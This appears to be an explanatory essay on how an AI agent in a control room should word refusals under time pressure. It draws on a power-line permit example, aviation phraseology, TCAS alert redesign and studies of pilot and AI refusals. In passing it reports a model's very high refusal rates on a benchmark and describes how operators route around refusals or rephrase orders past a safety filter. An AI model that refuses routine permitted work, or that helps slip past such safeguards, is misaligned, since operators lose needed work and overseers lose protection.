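# How an AI should word a refusal to an operator under time pressure

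## Refusals, operators and time pressure

An AI system that works beside a person in a control room, hospital ward, cockpit or command post will sometimes refuse an instruction. The person has to learn from the refusal message that the action has not happened, and work out what else to do about the problem behind the instruction. If they have only two minutes to act, reading a clumsy refusal uses up some of that time, whereas with an afternoon to spare it would only be irritating.

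Even when an AI is right to refuse, the refusal can fail because the operator misreads it, mistakes it for a software fault or spends the remaining seconds arguing with it. Designers therefore have to decide how short the message should be, what tone it should have, and whether it should include a reason or an alternative.

### An example from a control room

In an invented case, an operator at an electricity network company sees that Line A is carrying more current than its rating allows. In 120 seconds, protective equipment will disconnect ("trip") the line, and its power will shift to neighbouring lines, which may then overload. Line B, which runs alongside, is out of service. The operator tells an AI agent that controls the network's switches to re-energise Line B so that it takes some of the load. The agent declines because a repair crew holds a permit to work on Line B and the control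 room has no record that the crew has released it.

The permit, called a "clearance" in the US, protects the crew's lives. According to the *Electric Power Generation, Transmission, and Distribution eTool*, a guide from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, a designated crew member first asks the control room to shut the line down. The control room makes sure that every source of power is disconnected and tagged, and the crew then tests the line and connects it to earth. Before the line is switched back on, the crew member in charge has to warn every worker, check that they are all clear, make sure the earth connections are gone and report to the control room. OSHA's regulation lets only the person who requested the permit release it, unless the employer has transferred that responsibility, and the control-room operator cannot waive it.

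A crew halfway up a tower could hardly finish those steps in two minutes. But the crew may have packed up an hour ago and only the final report is missing, in which case one radio call would settle the matter. The agent has only the permit record, which supports a refusal worded "permit still open" but not one worded "crew on the line".

Time pressure means that the time left to act is short compared with the time needed to read, think and decide, so no fixed number of seconds defines it. Suppose that cutting some customers' supply would also relieve Line A but takes 30 seconds to work, and that calling the crew takes 60 seconds. An operator who wants to do both has only the remaining 30 seconds to read and decide.

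### The parts of a refusal

One possible message for this case is: "Not done: Line B stays off. Repair permit still open. I can cut 40 megawatts of demand at Eastfield now. Crew leader: radio channel 4." A designer could drop or reorder almost any part of it.

The opening words state that the action did not happen, which makes this an explicit refusal. An implicit refusal leaves the reader to infer that. One form is partial compliance, which Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, define as a reply that seems cooperative but is vague or incomplete and never states a refusal. In the control room, this might be a paragraph of general guidance on restoring a line, which the operator could easily take as a sign that the switching was under way.

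NERC's *Transmission Operations*, a reliability standard for the North American grid, requires a company that cannot comply with an operating instruction to inform whoever issued it. The company can prove its reason later, but it must be able to show, on request, the safety, equipment or legal requirement that prevented it from complying. The standard applies to companies and was not written with AI agents in mind, but a software designer could copy its approach of requiring notice first and justification later.

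The message is an explained refusal because it includes a reason, "Repair permit still open". A bare refusal includes neither a reason nor an alternative. "I can't answer that", which Zheng and colleagues give as an example of what they call direct refusal, is a bare refusal.

The agent has offered to cut 40 megawatts of demand at Eastfield as an alternative, but it has not made the cut. If the agent had already made the cut and reported it in the same message, it would have saved the seconds the operator needs to approve it, but customers would have lost power on the agent's initiative.

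The operator can use the radio channel to reach a person who can make the decision. Here that person is the crew leader, who is outside the control room, because the operator's own supervisor could not release the permit either. In other cases it might be a shift manager or a senior doctor.

"You should have checked the permit" and "Repair permit still open" concern the same fact, but only the first adds blame. Linguists who study politeness describe this difference in tone in terms of face, the public self-image that people want to protect. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes positive face, the wish that others approve of one's aims and self-image, from negative face, the claim to act freely. A remark's face threat is how much it damages either. A refusal on moral grounds expresses disapproval of what the person wanted, and any refusal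 may hinder what the person was trying to do. Wording can raise or lower the face threat but can seldom remove it.

### Two meanings of "operator"

The operator in this example is the person running the network with the agent's help. AI developers use the word differently. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the developer Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. It uses "operator" for companies and individuals that access the model through its programming interface, typically to build a product, and "user" for whoever converses with the finished product.

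In that vocabulary, the person at the control desk would normally be a user, and the operator would be the network company or its software supplier. An operator in the developers' sense is often absent during the conversation, and so has to settle any standard wording beforehand, in the standing instructions given to the model. The person at the desk reads that wording under time pressure, whether or not they have seen it before. Here "operator" means the person at the desk unless otherwise stated.

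### The grounds for refusing

The right content for a refusal depends partly on why the system refuses. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) proposes five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts an instruction. The table applies these conditions to the control room, with invented wordings.

| Test | Question | Possible refusal | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
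| Knowledge | Does the system know how to do it? | "Not done: no switching procedure for Line B." | Someone supplies the procedure |
| Capacity | Is it physically able to do it, now or normally? | "Not done: Line B switch not responding." | Someone works the switch on site |
| Priority and timing | Can it do it right now? | "Not yet done: Line C switching ends in 20 seconds." | The operator waits or reorders the tasks |
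| Social role | Does its role oblige it to do this for this person? | "Not done: your login does not cover Line B." | An authorised colleague gives the instruction |
| Permissibility | Would it violate a rule or principle? | "Not done: repair permit open on Line B." | The crew leader releases the permit |

The phrase "I can't do that" would fit every row, so the operator can't tell from it why the AI refused. An operator who reads "can't" as a technical failure has good reason to try the switch from another terminal. If the AI refused because a crew is on the line, doing so could endanger them.

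Briggs and Scheutz programmed a small humanoid robot to word each refusal according to the reason for it. The software ran its checks in order, and the check that failed determined the reply. If the robot had no plan for a task, it would reply that it did not know how. In the demonstration, the robot stood on a desk and a person told it to walk forward. It had a plan for this, but its sonar detected no surface ahead, so it replied that it could not comply because there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the instruction, the robot had already stored the fact that support was missing, so the software rejected the goal before attempting it and the robot replied, "But, it is unsafe."

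The hazard was the same both times, but the first reply is better for a hurried reader because it names what would have to change, while the other reply was only "unsafe". The person then promised to catch the robot, the software treated the promise as an exception to its safety rule, and the robot walked on the next command. That is harmless enough on a desk, but an operator typing "the crew is clear" is not enough to lift a refusal when only the crew leader can release the permit. Giving a reason tells the operator what would lift the refusal, but the system still needs a way to check that it has happened.

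The last two tests take a little more unpacking. Briggs and Scheutz write the rule for accepting an instruction as

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

An agent adopts a goal if it has an obligation to achieve it and no permission to leave it undone. The obligation comes from social roles. A supervisor's wish creates one, unless the goal is reserved for an administrator. The permission comes from principles, and the demonstration includes only one: any agent may leave undone an action that could harm someone.

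In the control room, the operator is entitled to give switching orders, so the agent's obligation to follow them stands. The agent refuses only because this order could harm the crew, and it doesn't need to question the operator's authority. If the operator had instead told the agent to mark the permit as released, which is the crew leader's responsibility, the agent would have to refuse on the grounds that the operator's role doesn't cover that order. That refusal would be more face-threatening because it concerns the operator's standing, so a designer has more reason to word it carefully.

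In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) sort the five tests into objective grounds (knowledge and capacity), practical grounds (priority) and normative grounds (role and permissibility). Danger is harder to classify. Briggs and Scheutz handle it under permissibility, but Slavkovik and colleagues count their own examples of danger as objective because evidence can establish them. The classification affects the wording, since a refusal on objective grounds tends to state a fact ("permit open"), while one on normative grounds tends to state a rule ("re-energising is prohibited"). The fact is usually more useful to someone deciding what to do next.

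The rules for people running the power grid allow a narrower set of grounds for refusal. Under the NERC standard, a company may decline an operating instruction only if it physically cannot carry it out or if doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. These exceptions correspond to capacity and permissibility, and do not include having something more important to do.

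### What the operator may do next

Line A is still about to trip after a refusal, so the episode continues. The operator may accept the refusal and take the alternative, or may persist in one of several ways.

An override uses a sanctioned means to make the system proceed, such as a confirmation button the company provides. A workaround reaches the refused result by an unsanctioned route, such as closing the switch from another terminal or asking the agent to "test" it. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013), in *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, define workarounds somewhat more widely, as behaviour that may depart from prescribed procedure and gets round a perceived hindrance to meet a goal. The word "perceived" matters because people work around what looks to them like an obstacle, whether or not its designers meant it as a protection. Escalation can mean either that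 the operator takes the disagreement to a higher authority or that the exchange becomes more heated.

An operator's options depend on the kind of block. A soft stop lets the user proceed after acknowledging a warning or entering a reason, while a hard stop stays in place until a third party releases it. The open permit is a hard stop. Slavkovik and colleagues would keep it that way, because they hold that users should not be able to override a refusal that protects bystanders.

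### The competing views

One view is that a refusal should use the same few words every time, so that the operator recognises it at a glance, but a stock phrase cannot include the details of the case. Another is that the reason should come first, because an operator who knows about the permit can check it, correct a mistaken record or call the crew. Slavkovik and colleagues go furthest here and regard a machine's non-compliance as meaningless unless the machine can give considered reasons for it. A third view is that the most useful words offer another way to solve the operator's problem, which is the overload on Line A, not the state of Line B. However, an alternative chosen in haste may be a bad one, and the operator will have little time to judge it.

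The sample message about Eastfield includes something from each view in about 25 words. The views differ on which words should come first and on what to cut if the message must be even shorter.

The right tone for a refusal is also disputed. Briggs and colleagues hypothesize that only brief, to-the-point rejections will be effective under high time pressure, that serious potential harm calls for direct and clear phrasing, and that formal settings call for explicit politeness. A control room in an emergency is hurried, dangerous and formal at once, so the third hypothesis is in tension with the other two. Another question is whether a refusal should ever contain a moral judgement of the person who gave the order.

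Better wording will help if people override refusals because they do not understand the message, but it can do much less if the cause is a long run of mistaken refusals or a heavy workload. There is also disagreement about whether the message should name the person who can overrule the refusal. Including the name may save the operator a search when time is short, but it may also encourage operators to appeal every refusal. People who read chatbot replies at leisure have time to weigh a courteous explanation, and their preferences may not hold for someone with 120 seconds left. Testing whether they do would show how much of the research on refusals a control-room designer can use.

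## The case for a few fixed words

The case for giving an AI short, fixed refusals rests largely on aviation's experience. Pilots and air traffic controllers share a radio channel and sometimes have only seconds to act, so they refuse each other's instructions and requests with a standard word, "unable". A listener who knows a phrase recognises it at once and can turn to the problem behind it, rather than waiting for an unfamiliar sentence to end and then working out what it meant.

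According to ICAO's *Manual of Radiotelephony* (2007), a handbook from the UN's civil aviation agency, non-standard phrasing has contributed to incidents and accidents. ICAO asks for clear, brief messages, partly because many listeners are working in a second language. It also tells speakers to avoid courtesies and speak no faster than 100 words a minute.

### What "unable" means

ICAO defines "unable" as "I cannot comply with your request, instruction, or clearance", with a note that a reason normally follows. (A clearance is a controller's permission to proceed.) In the manual's example, a controller tells an airliner to cross a point called Wicken at or above flight level 150 (roughly 15,000 feet), or else stay at flight level 130. The pilot answers "unable to cross Wicken FL 150 due weight, maintaining FL 130". The controller now knows that the aircraft is too heavy to make the climb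 and will stay at flight level 130.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for less explanation. The FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026) defines "unable" as inability to comply with a specific instruction, request or clearance, and does not mention a reason. Under the FAA's rules for controllers, *Chapter 2. General Control*, a controller who turns down a request says "unable" and, "time permitting, a reason". A controller who tells a pilot to do something "immediately" also includes the reason if there is time. ICAO normally expects a reason and the FAA expects one only when time allows, but both put the refusal first.

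"Unable" also belongs to a small set of replies with separate meanings. "Roger" means only that the speaker has received the message, while "wilco" means the speaker will comply. "Stand by" asks the other person to wait, and both ICAO and the FAA specify that it is neither an approval nor a denial. The FAA gives controllers four ways to answer a request: approve it, approve it with restrictions, refuse it with "unable", or reply "stand by". An AI agent that answers "Understood, looking at Line B now" has given the equivalent of "roger", and a hurried operator could easily take it for "wilco".

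### A collision alert that some pilots obeyed backwards

A cockpit alert also had to be reworded because pilots misunderstood it. The alert was an instruction, not a refusal, so it is only an analogy, but the pilots had even less time than the operator in the control room.

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) tracks nearby aircraft by querying their transponders. *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (Chludzinski, 2009) explains that the system estimates the time until two aircraft are closest. When that time falls below a threshold, typically 25 to 30 seconds, the system issues a vertical command, such as "Climb, climb", known as a resolution advisory.

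Version 7.0, which Europe made compulsory in 2000, included the advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". It always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, and the flight instruments displayed the new rate of 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet a minute. The spoken words included neither the rate nor a direction, and "adjust" could mean "increase" as well as "reduce". According to *Separation Anxiety* (2009), an article in the aviation safety magazine *AeroSafety World*, this alert made up nearly two-thirds of all advisories in European airspace. It came mainly when aircraft were levelling off at altitudes that controllers had assigned.

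Some pilots did the opposite of what the advisory meant. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots from the European air navigation organisation, illustrates one such encounter. An aircraft was changing height at 2,500 feet a minute, and the advisory called for the pilot to reduce this to 1,000. The pilot instead increased it to 4,500 while the other aircraft was receiving "Climb, climb". EUROCONTROL says luck prevented accidents in these cases. IFALPA's *TCAS version 7.1* (2012), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation, reports that analysts found up to 23 wrong responses a year. That figure counts only detected cases, and it does not give an error rate without the total number of alerts.

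European specialists first tried training, with instructors reminding pilots that the alert always called for a reduction in vertical speed. AeroSafety World reports that the specialists thought training alone had not worked. In December 2008, however, FAA representative John Marksteiner asked whether clarifying the alert's meaning and improving training might still be a better use of money than refitting existing aircraft.

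Version 7.1 replaced the alert with "Level off, level off", which always means a vertical speed of zero. The EU required this version in new aircraft from March 2012 and in older ones by December 2015.

The new alert's main improvement is that it names one action. Both alerts have four words, but the new one is a little quicker to say, and because it repeats a two-word phrase, a pilot who catches only half of it still hears the whole instruction. The designers could name one action only because they had also simplified the manoeuvre, from four possible rates to one. The simpler manoeuvre also helped with a separate problem. Under version 7.0, some pilots who slowed down correctly still drifted through their assigned altitude at the permitted rate, which could set off an alert in another aircraft.

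Simulations before the release supported the new manoeuvre. Chludzinski compared the two versions in about 8.4 million simulated two-aircraft encounters, which the FAA had designed to stress the system. A near-collision meant less than 100 feet of vertical separation at the aircraft's closest point. The change to "Level off" resolved 60 near-collisions and caused problems in 17 other encounters. In all 60, either one pilot was ignoring the advisories or one aircraft had no TCAS.

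AeroSafety World also describes simulations that EUROCONTROL's contractors ran on recorded traffic around Boston and New York. In six months of Boston data, "Adjust vertical speed" was the initial advisory in 92 of 992 encounters, or 9%, far below its share in Europe. The new advisory, "Level off", caused no conflicts with a third aircraft in the Boston simulations. In the New York study, a single "Level off" could replace a rapid series of increasingly strict "Adjust" alerts.

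None of this measured comprehension. The simulated pilots in Chludzinski's study either followed an advisory perfectly or ignored it, so they could not misunderstand it. The results favour the new manoeuvre, but they cannot show how many fewer real pilots went the wrong way after the words changed.

Clear words alone are not enough. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar report in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* that most pilots monitored in the airspace around Boston did not respond promptly and correctly to advisories, and a relatively high percentage moved in the opposite direction. The possible reasons they list include a conflicting instruction from a controller, confidence that the other aircraft was in sight, high workload and misread displays. Better wording might help with misread displays, but hardly with the first two.

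The word "Adjust" left out the direction, so pilots had to supply the most important fact themselves, and some got it wrong. A refusal worded "Unable to process this request normally" would leave the operator in a similar position, because it could mean that the line is on, off or halfway through switching.

### What each word costs

Long messages also use up time. A message of *n* words at *r* words a minute takes 60*n*/*r* seconds to speak. At 150 words a minute, a reasonable pace for ordinary speech, each word takes 0.4 seconds.

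For comparison, here is a refusal of 80 words that an AI might plausibly give in the control room:

> I understand that Line A is close to tripping and that you want to relieve it. Unfortunately, I can't re-energise Line B at the moment, because our records show that a repair crew still holds an open permit on it. Re-energising it could put the crew at serious risk. If you can confirm with the crew leader that everyone is clear and the permit has been released, I'll be happy to do the switching.

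Every sentence is relevant and accurate. The table compares it with shorter messages, including the 25-word one that offered to cut demand at Eastfield.

| Refusal | Words | Seconds at 150 words a minute | Share of 120 seconds | Seconds at ICAO's limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not done. Line B still off." | 6 | 2.4 | 2% | 3.6 |
| "Not done. Line B still off. Permit open. Crew leader: channel 4." | 12 | 4.8 | 4% | 7.2 |
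| The message with the Eastfield offer | 25 | 10 | 8% | 15 |
| The courteous version above | 80 | 32 | 27% | 48 |

An operator who wants both to call the crew and to cut demand has only 30 seconds to spare. The 80-word version takes 32 seconds, or 27% of the total time, so it runs 2 seconds over, while the 12-word version leaves about 25 seconds.

The order of the words also matters. In the long version, the operator does not learn that Line B is staying off until the 24th word, 9.6 seconds in, whereas "Not done" takes 0.8 seconds to say.

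These figures apply to speech. Most people read faster than anyone talks, and a reader can skip ahead, so extra length causes less delay on a screen. It still causes some, because the operator has to find the important words while also watching Line A. The calculation also leaves out thinking time, and a message too terse to understand could waste more time than it saves.

### What the message must always include

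Even in its shortest refusal, the agent has to tell the operator that it did not carry out the command and what state the system is now in.

The reason is what human factors researchers call automation surprise. An operator makes decisions believing that a machine is doing one thing, then finds that it is doing another. Pilots have experienced this with autopilots, for example when the aircraft was in a different mode from the one they thought they had selected. A refusal that the operator doesn't notice can lead to the same surprise. They wait for Line B to come on and Line A's load to fall, and after 90 seconds it is too late to cut demand as well.

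The same error has happened in reverse, with fatal results, when TCAS was wrong about what a pilot was doing. Version 7.0 could switch an advisory from "climb" to "descend" during an encounter, but its calculations assumed that the pilot of its own aircraft was following the current advisory. If the pilot was instead obeying a controller, for example, the software could keep an advisory that would work only if followed. Zeitlin and colleagues cite a near-collision over Japan and the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, as cases in which switching the advisory might have prevented the outcome.

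Version 7.1 checks the aircraft's vertical speed and stops assuming that the pilot is following the advisory if the speed shows otherwise. In Chludzinski's simulations of encounters in which one pilot ignored the advisory, version 7.1 prevented 648 near-collisions that occurred under version 7.0 but introduced 40 new ones. Several software changes contributed to that result, but checking for compliance was the main one. When an AI refuses an order, the operator likewise needs to know that it isn't complying, and the refusal message is the quickest way to tell them.

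The refusal would have to include the state of the equipment as well as "not done". Re-energising a line can take several switching steps, and an agent might discover the open permit only after completing one. "Not done" would then be true of the order as a whole but misleading about the equipment. The agent would have to report something like "Stopped. Line B isolator closed, breaker open." If nothing has moved, it can say "still off". ICAO's model refusal includes the same kind of information in "maintaining FL 130".

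The message should also name the line. Pilots repeat critical instructions back to the controller, who listens for mistakes. In one of ICAO's examples, a pilot repeats a pressure setting of 1003 as 1013 and the controller corrects it. If the agent had mistaken "Line B" for "Line D", the operator could catch the error from a refusal that named Line D, but not from "Not done" alone.

The shortest adequate refusal in this case is therefore "Not done. Line B still off." "Unable" is shorter than "Not done" but would be a worse opening, because it has the same ambiguity as "I can't do that". The FAA (2022) advises pilots to say "unable" to any instruction they cannot safely comply with, so the word covers both a pilot's judgement about safety and an aircraft that physically cannot climb. "Not done" is true whatever the grounds for refusing, because it reports only what happened.

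### Whether a bare refusal can be checked

The operator cannot check the six-word message, which would be a weakness even if users did not dislike bare refusals. The permit record may be out of date, but an operator who does not know that it caused the refusal has no reason to call the crew leader, and may try another terminal instead. A pilot's bare "unable" to a controller is safer, because nobody on the ground can fly the aircraft in the pilot's place.

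A defender of short wording could answer that the agent should send the refusal at once and add the reason if there is time, in line with the FAA's rule for controllers. The operator would then get the most urgent information first, but would have to guess the reason when time is shortest.

Fixed wording can include a reason. In the UK CAA's *Appendix 1 to AMC1 SERA.14001 General*, the British regulator's list of standard radio phrases, a pilot whose equipment no longer meets the standard for closely spaced flight levels reports "unable RVSM due equipment". The phrase for refusing a departure route has a blank for the reasons. EASA's *AMC and GM to SERA*, guidance from the EU's aviation regulator, includes a phrase for a pilot whose controller has given an instruction that contradicts a collision advisory. The pilot replies "Unable, TCAS RA", and the controller answers "roger". Three words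 are enough because both have learned beforehand that the advisory takes precedence.

"Permit open" could work the same way, since a control-room operator already knows what an open permit means and who can release it. "Not done. Line B still off. Permit open." has eight words and takes 3.2 seconds. The two added words take 0.8 seconds, less than the operator would need to ask "Why not?" and hear the answer.

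A designer could prepare a short reason of this kind for each common ground for refusal, though some cases will fit none of them. ICAO likewise does not intend its standard phrases to cover every situation. When none fits, it expects pilots and controllers to use plain language that is just as clear and concise.

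## The case for stating the reason

The main argument for giving a reason is that the agent may be wrong, and the operator may be the only person who can tell. Suppose the crew leader radioed the control room ten minutes ago to release the permit on Line B. The operator took the call and wrote the confirmation code on a notepad, but forgot to enter it because Line A's load had started to climb. The agent checks the permit record, finds no release and refuses.

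The message "Not done. Line B still off" alone gives the operator no reason to think of the notepad. If the agent adds "No crew release on record", the operator can see what went wrong and enter the code within seconds. A more capable agent would have had the same problem, because the information it needed was on paper.

Stating the reason also helps when the agent is right to refuse, because an operator who knows that people may still be working on the line is less likely to try another terminal.

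### How pilots correct each other

Fischer and Orasanu (1999) made a similar argument about airline crews in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*. They studied how pilots correct each other's mistakes, not how they refuse orders. But like the agent, a first officer who thinks the captain is flying into a storm has to contradict the person in charge, sometimes with little time.

In the first of four studies, 157 male pilots from three US airlines (69 captains and 88 first officers) read eight short descriptions of incidents and wrote down exactly what they would say. In one, the radar showed heavy rain 25 miles ahead and the other pilot was holding course towards it. Captains mostly gave commands, such as "Turn 30° right". First officers mostly gave hints, such as "That return at 25 miles looks mean", which pointed out the problem without asking for anything.

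Captains and first officers both became more direct when the risk was higher. Commands rose from 47% to 63% of captains' requests. First officers' use of what Fischer and Orasanu call crew obligation statements, such as "I think we need to deviate right about now", rose from 4% to 16%. But hints were still first officers' most common choice in high-risk incidents.

A hint of this kind gives a reason without stating the request. If an AI refuses by saying only "The permit on Line B is still open", the operator likewise has to infer the refusal, so the AI must say "Not done" before giving the reason.

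The second study repeated the first with 376 pilots from three European countries. Captains and first officers differed less than in the US. European captains were more likely than American ones to correct a first officer by just pointing out the problem, and European first officers were more likely to give commands. When the risk was high, some first officers switched mainly to commands, while others hardly changed their wording.

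For the third study, Fischer and Orasanu compared 31 female US pilots with men of similar experience from the first study. Rank affected how direct the pilots were more than gender did. The women stated the problem or the goal with 64% of their requests, while the matched men showed no clear preference for or against doing so. Politeness may not explain the women's choice, even though a reason softens a request, because the larger group of men in the first study also gave reasons with 63% of their more direct requests.

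Fischer and Orasanu therefore suggested that a reason also lets other crew members see why an action is necessary and check that the speaker has understood the problem and chosen the best response. An operator who reads "No crew release on record" can understand and check the agent's refusal in the same way.

The fourth study tested whether pilots valued reasons. Sixty-three pilots from a US airline (31 captains and 32 first officers) rated how effective different messages would be in getting them to do what the speaker wanted. Half saw messages that included a reason, in the form of a problem or goal statement, and half saw the same messages without one. The pilots who saw reasons rated the messages as more effective, and the two groups rated them as equally direct.

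Both ranks also rated "we need to" statements above commands, even for high-risk incidents, although the gap narrowed as the risk rose. Hints were rated higher when the mistake was embarrassing. The pilots thus preferred messages unlike those that pilots in the earlier studies had written. Fischer and Orasanu thought crews might find it hard to change how they habitually speak to superiors and subordinates, and recommended training with examples.

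These are ratings of written messages that no one had to act on. The definition of "effective" also included keeping a good atmosphere in the crew, so a pilot could have given a message with a reason a high score for being pleasant. The two accounts of the study explain the result differently. Fischer's final report to NASA, *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, credits the cognitive benefit of reasons and not their politeness, while the joint paper concludes that pilots thought reasons fostered a positive crew climate. The equal scores for directness don't rule out friendliness as the explanation, because a message can be both direct and friendly. To find out whether reasons help people catch errors, researchers would have to give crews some false reasons and count how many they noticed.

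### Reasons wear thin when refusals are frequent

More recently, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested reasons in AI refusals in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 people in the US a series of 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, each with a prewritten reply. Some replies were correct and some were deliberately false. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

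One of the five groups saw no refusals. Two groups saw 2 refusals among the 18 replies, and the other two saw 4. In each pair, one group saw only that the AI was "unable to answer that question", while the other also saw a reason, either that the AI had not found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

With two refusals, stating the reason raised average satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make an occasional refusal more acceptable but cannot make up for a system that keeps failing to answer.

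Frequency may not be the whole explanation. The group that saw four refusals with reasons saw each of the two stock reasons twice, and its members may have learned less from a reason they had already read. A control-room agent's reasons would name different lines and permits, so they might stay useful for longer. Participants also could not act on the reasons by supplying the missing information, whereas an operator can call the crew leader.

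Satisfaction is a doubtful guide to what an operator needs. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. The reasons given for refusals also made no difference to how participants rated the system overall.

Nahar and colleagues also measured the need for cognitive closure, which is how strongly someone wants a definite answer and dislikes ambiguity. They found no sign that people with a high need for closure were especially dissatisfied with individual refusals, though they had expected this. However, these people rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that sometimes did, while other participants showed no such difference. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared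 with 0.93 for people with a low need for closure.

Giving reasons did not improve the overall ratings that people with a high need for closure gave to refusing systems, and the effect of reasons on satisfaction with refusals did not depend on need for closure. In a separate set of questions at the end, however, people with an average or high need for closure viewed AI refusals less negatively if they had seen reasons. A network company should not respond by letting its agent guess more often, because the people who most want a definite answer are also the most likely to believe a wrong one.

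The company's choice of model will affect how often its operators see a refusal. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI models choose between safe and risky bets, and reports very high refusal rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Choosing a bet is very different from switching a power line, but if a model also refuses routine switching orders, giving better reasons is unlikely to keep operators patient with it.

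### Which reasons an operator can act on

An agent can word the same refusal as an inability, a rule, an ethical judgement or a missing fact. The table shows all four versions for the open permit on Line B.

| Kind of reason | Possible wording | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | "I can't switch Line B." | Look for another way to close the switch, which could endanger the crew |
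| Rule | "Switching under an open permit is prohibited." | Work out which permit is meant and whether it is really open |
| Ethics | "It would be wrong to put the crew at risk." | Agree, or argue that there is no risk |
| Missing fact | "No crew release on record." | Find the release or call the crew leader |

The version that states the missing fact is the most useful of the four because the operator learns what the agent relied on and what would change its answer. The version that cites the rule is accurate, but the operator has to work out how the rule applies. The ethical version is the hardest to check, and operators may hear it as blame.

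The first wording is misleading, because the agent could switch the line and is declining to. But if the switch on Line B has failed, the operator can act on "Switch not responding" by sending someone to the site or giving up on Line B.

A rule is sometimes also the best reason to give. If the company never allows its agent to switch a certain line, no fact the operator supplies will change the answer. Telling them "Line E is manual only" will save them from spending their last 120 seconds looking for one.

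An AI can also have more than one reason to refuse an instruction. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues studied this in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, using videos of a small humanoid robot. A person told the robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto someone who was asleep. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, so each order was to some degree both wrong and difficult for the robot. Each of the 97 participants saw three such orders and chose the best of four refusals for each.

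| Content of the refusal | Times chosen | Share of 291 choices |
|---|---|---|
| The action would be wrong | 132 | 45% |
| It would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 | 43% |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 | 4% |
| No reason | 20 | 7% |

Nearly nine in ten choices included the moral reason, and people split almost evenly on whether to add the practical one. Their preferences hardly changed with how harmful or difficult the action was. Some who wanted only the moral reason thought the practical one was irrelevant. Others wanted both so that people would know what the robot could do, or because they thought giving both would discourage further requests.

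Hanson and colleagues point out that a robot with two reasons to refuse can mislead by giving only one. If it mentions only its weak arm, it implies that it would have obeyed with a stronger one. If it mentions only that the action is wrong, it implies that it is physically able to do it.

Either mistake could be serious in the control room. Suppose Line B has an open permit and its remote-controlled switch has failed. If the agent reports only the failed switch, the operator may send someone to close it by hand while the crew is still on the line. If it reports only the missing release, the operator may spend 60 seconds getting one and then discover that the switch doesn't work.

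The agent should state the missing release first, because overlooking it could kill someone. It should also mention the failed switch, so the operator doesn't waste a minute trying to save Line A by calling the crew leader. "Not done. Line B still off. No crew release on record, and switch not responding" has 15 words and takes 6 seconds to say at 150 words a minute.

Most of the participants also preferred this order, but for a different reason. They were judging whether a robot should speak up about an obvious wrong, they were in no hurry, and they had been told beforehand what the robot found difficult. Hanson and colleagues note that people might want shorter explanations under time pressure.

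An agent that may have several grounds for refusing should finish all its checks before it picks the reason to give first. If its software ran Briggs and Scheutz's five tests in the order listed earlier and reported only the first failure, it would stop at the capacity test and report the broken switch. It would never reach the permissibility test, which covers the permit.

### What developers ask of their models

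The two developers with the best-known published rules both ask their models to be open about what they are doing, but this openness does not require the models to explain every refusal.

Under the constitution that Anthropic's Askell and colleagues published in January 2026, Claude "does not need to share its reasons for declining" if it judges withholding them prudent (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). It should still be open about not helping, and if it helps only in part, it should make the shortfall clear and not pass off weaker work as its best. The FAA also lets controllers leave out the reason, but because of a lack of time rather than prudence.

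An agent in a control room could sometimes be justified in withholding its reason. If it suspects that an intruder is using a stolen login, answering "No crew release on record" would show the intruder which record to forge. The agent could instead answer "Not done. Line B still off. Reason withheld." A genuine operator would then at least know that the refusal was deliberate and not a software fault.

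OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An August update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that the model should make its actions legible and flag any disagreement with decisions.

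A model that follows these principles should not claim that it can't switch Line B when it is refusing to. It should also admit that it knows only what the permit record contains. But a model can be truthful in everything it says and still not explain why it refused.

Developers also explain their models' behaviour in published documents. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced, described itself as the company's main means of transparency. It may satisfy a researcher or a regulator, but no operator will read it while Line A is about to trip. A network company that wants a reason in every refusal should therefore write that requirement into the agent's standing instructions and test whether the agent follows it.

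### Refusals from a safety filter

Many AI products run a separate program, a safety filter, that screens what people send to the model and what the model writes back. If the filter blocks an exchange, the software around the model may receive only a code that marks it as blocked, with no reason. Rules about what the model should disclose do not help in these cases, because the model does not write the refusal.

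If the operator in the control room orders Line B on and sees a blank panel or "Request failed", they would probably assume a fault and try again, or go to another terminal.

The operator would also learn nothing about the permit from the block. A general-purpose filter checks for dangerous content, not open permits, so it might stop a harmless order for containing a phrase like "kill the feed". The operator might get the order past the filter by rephrasing it, but that would not make Line B safer to switch on.

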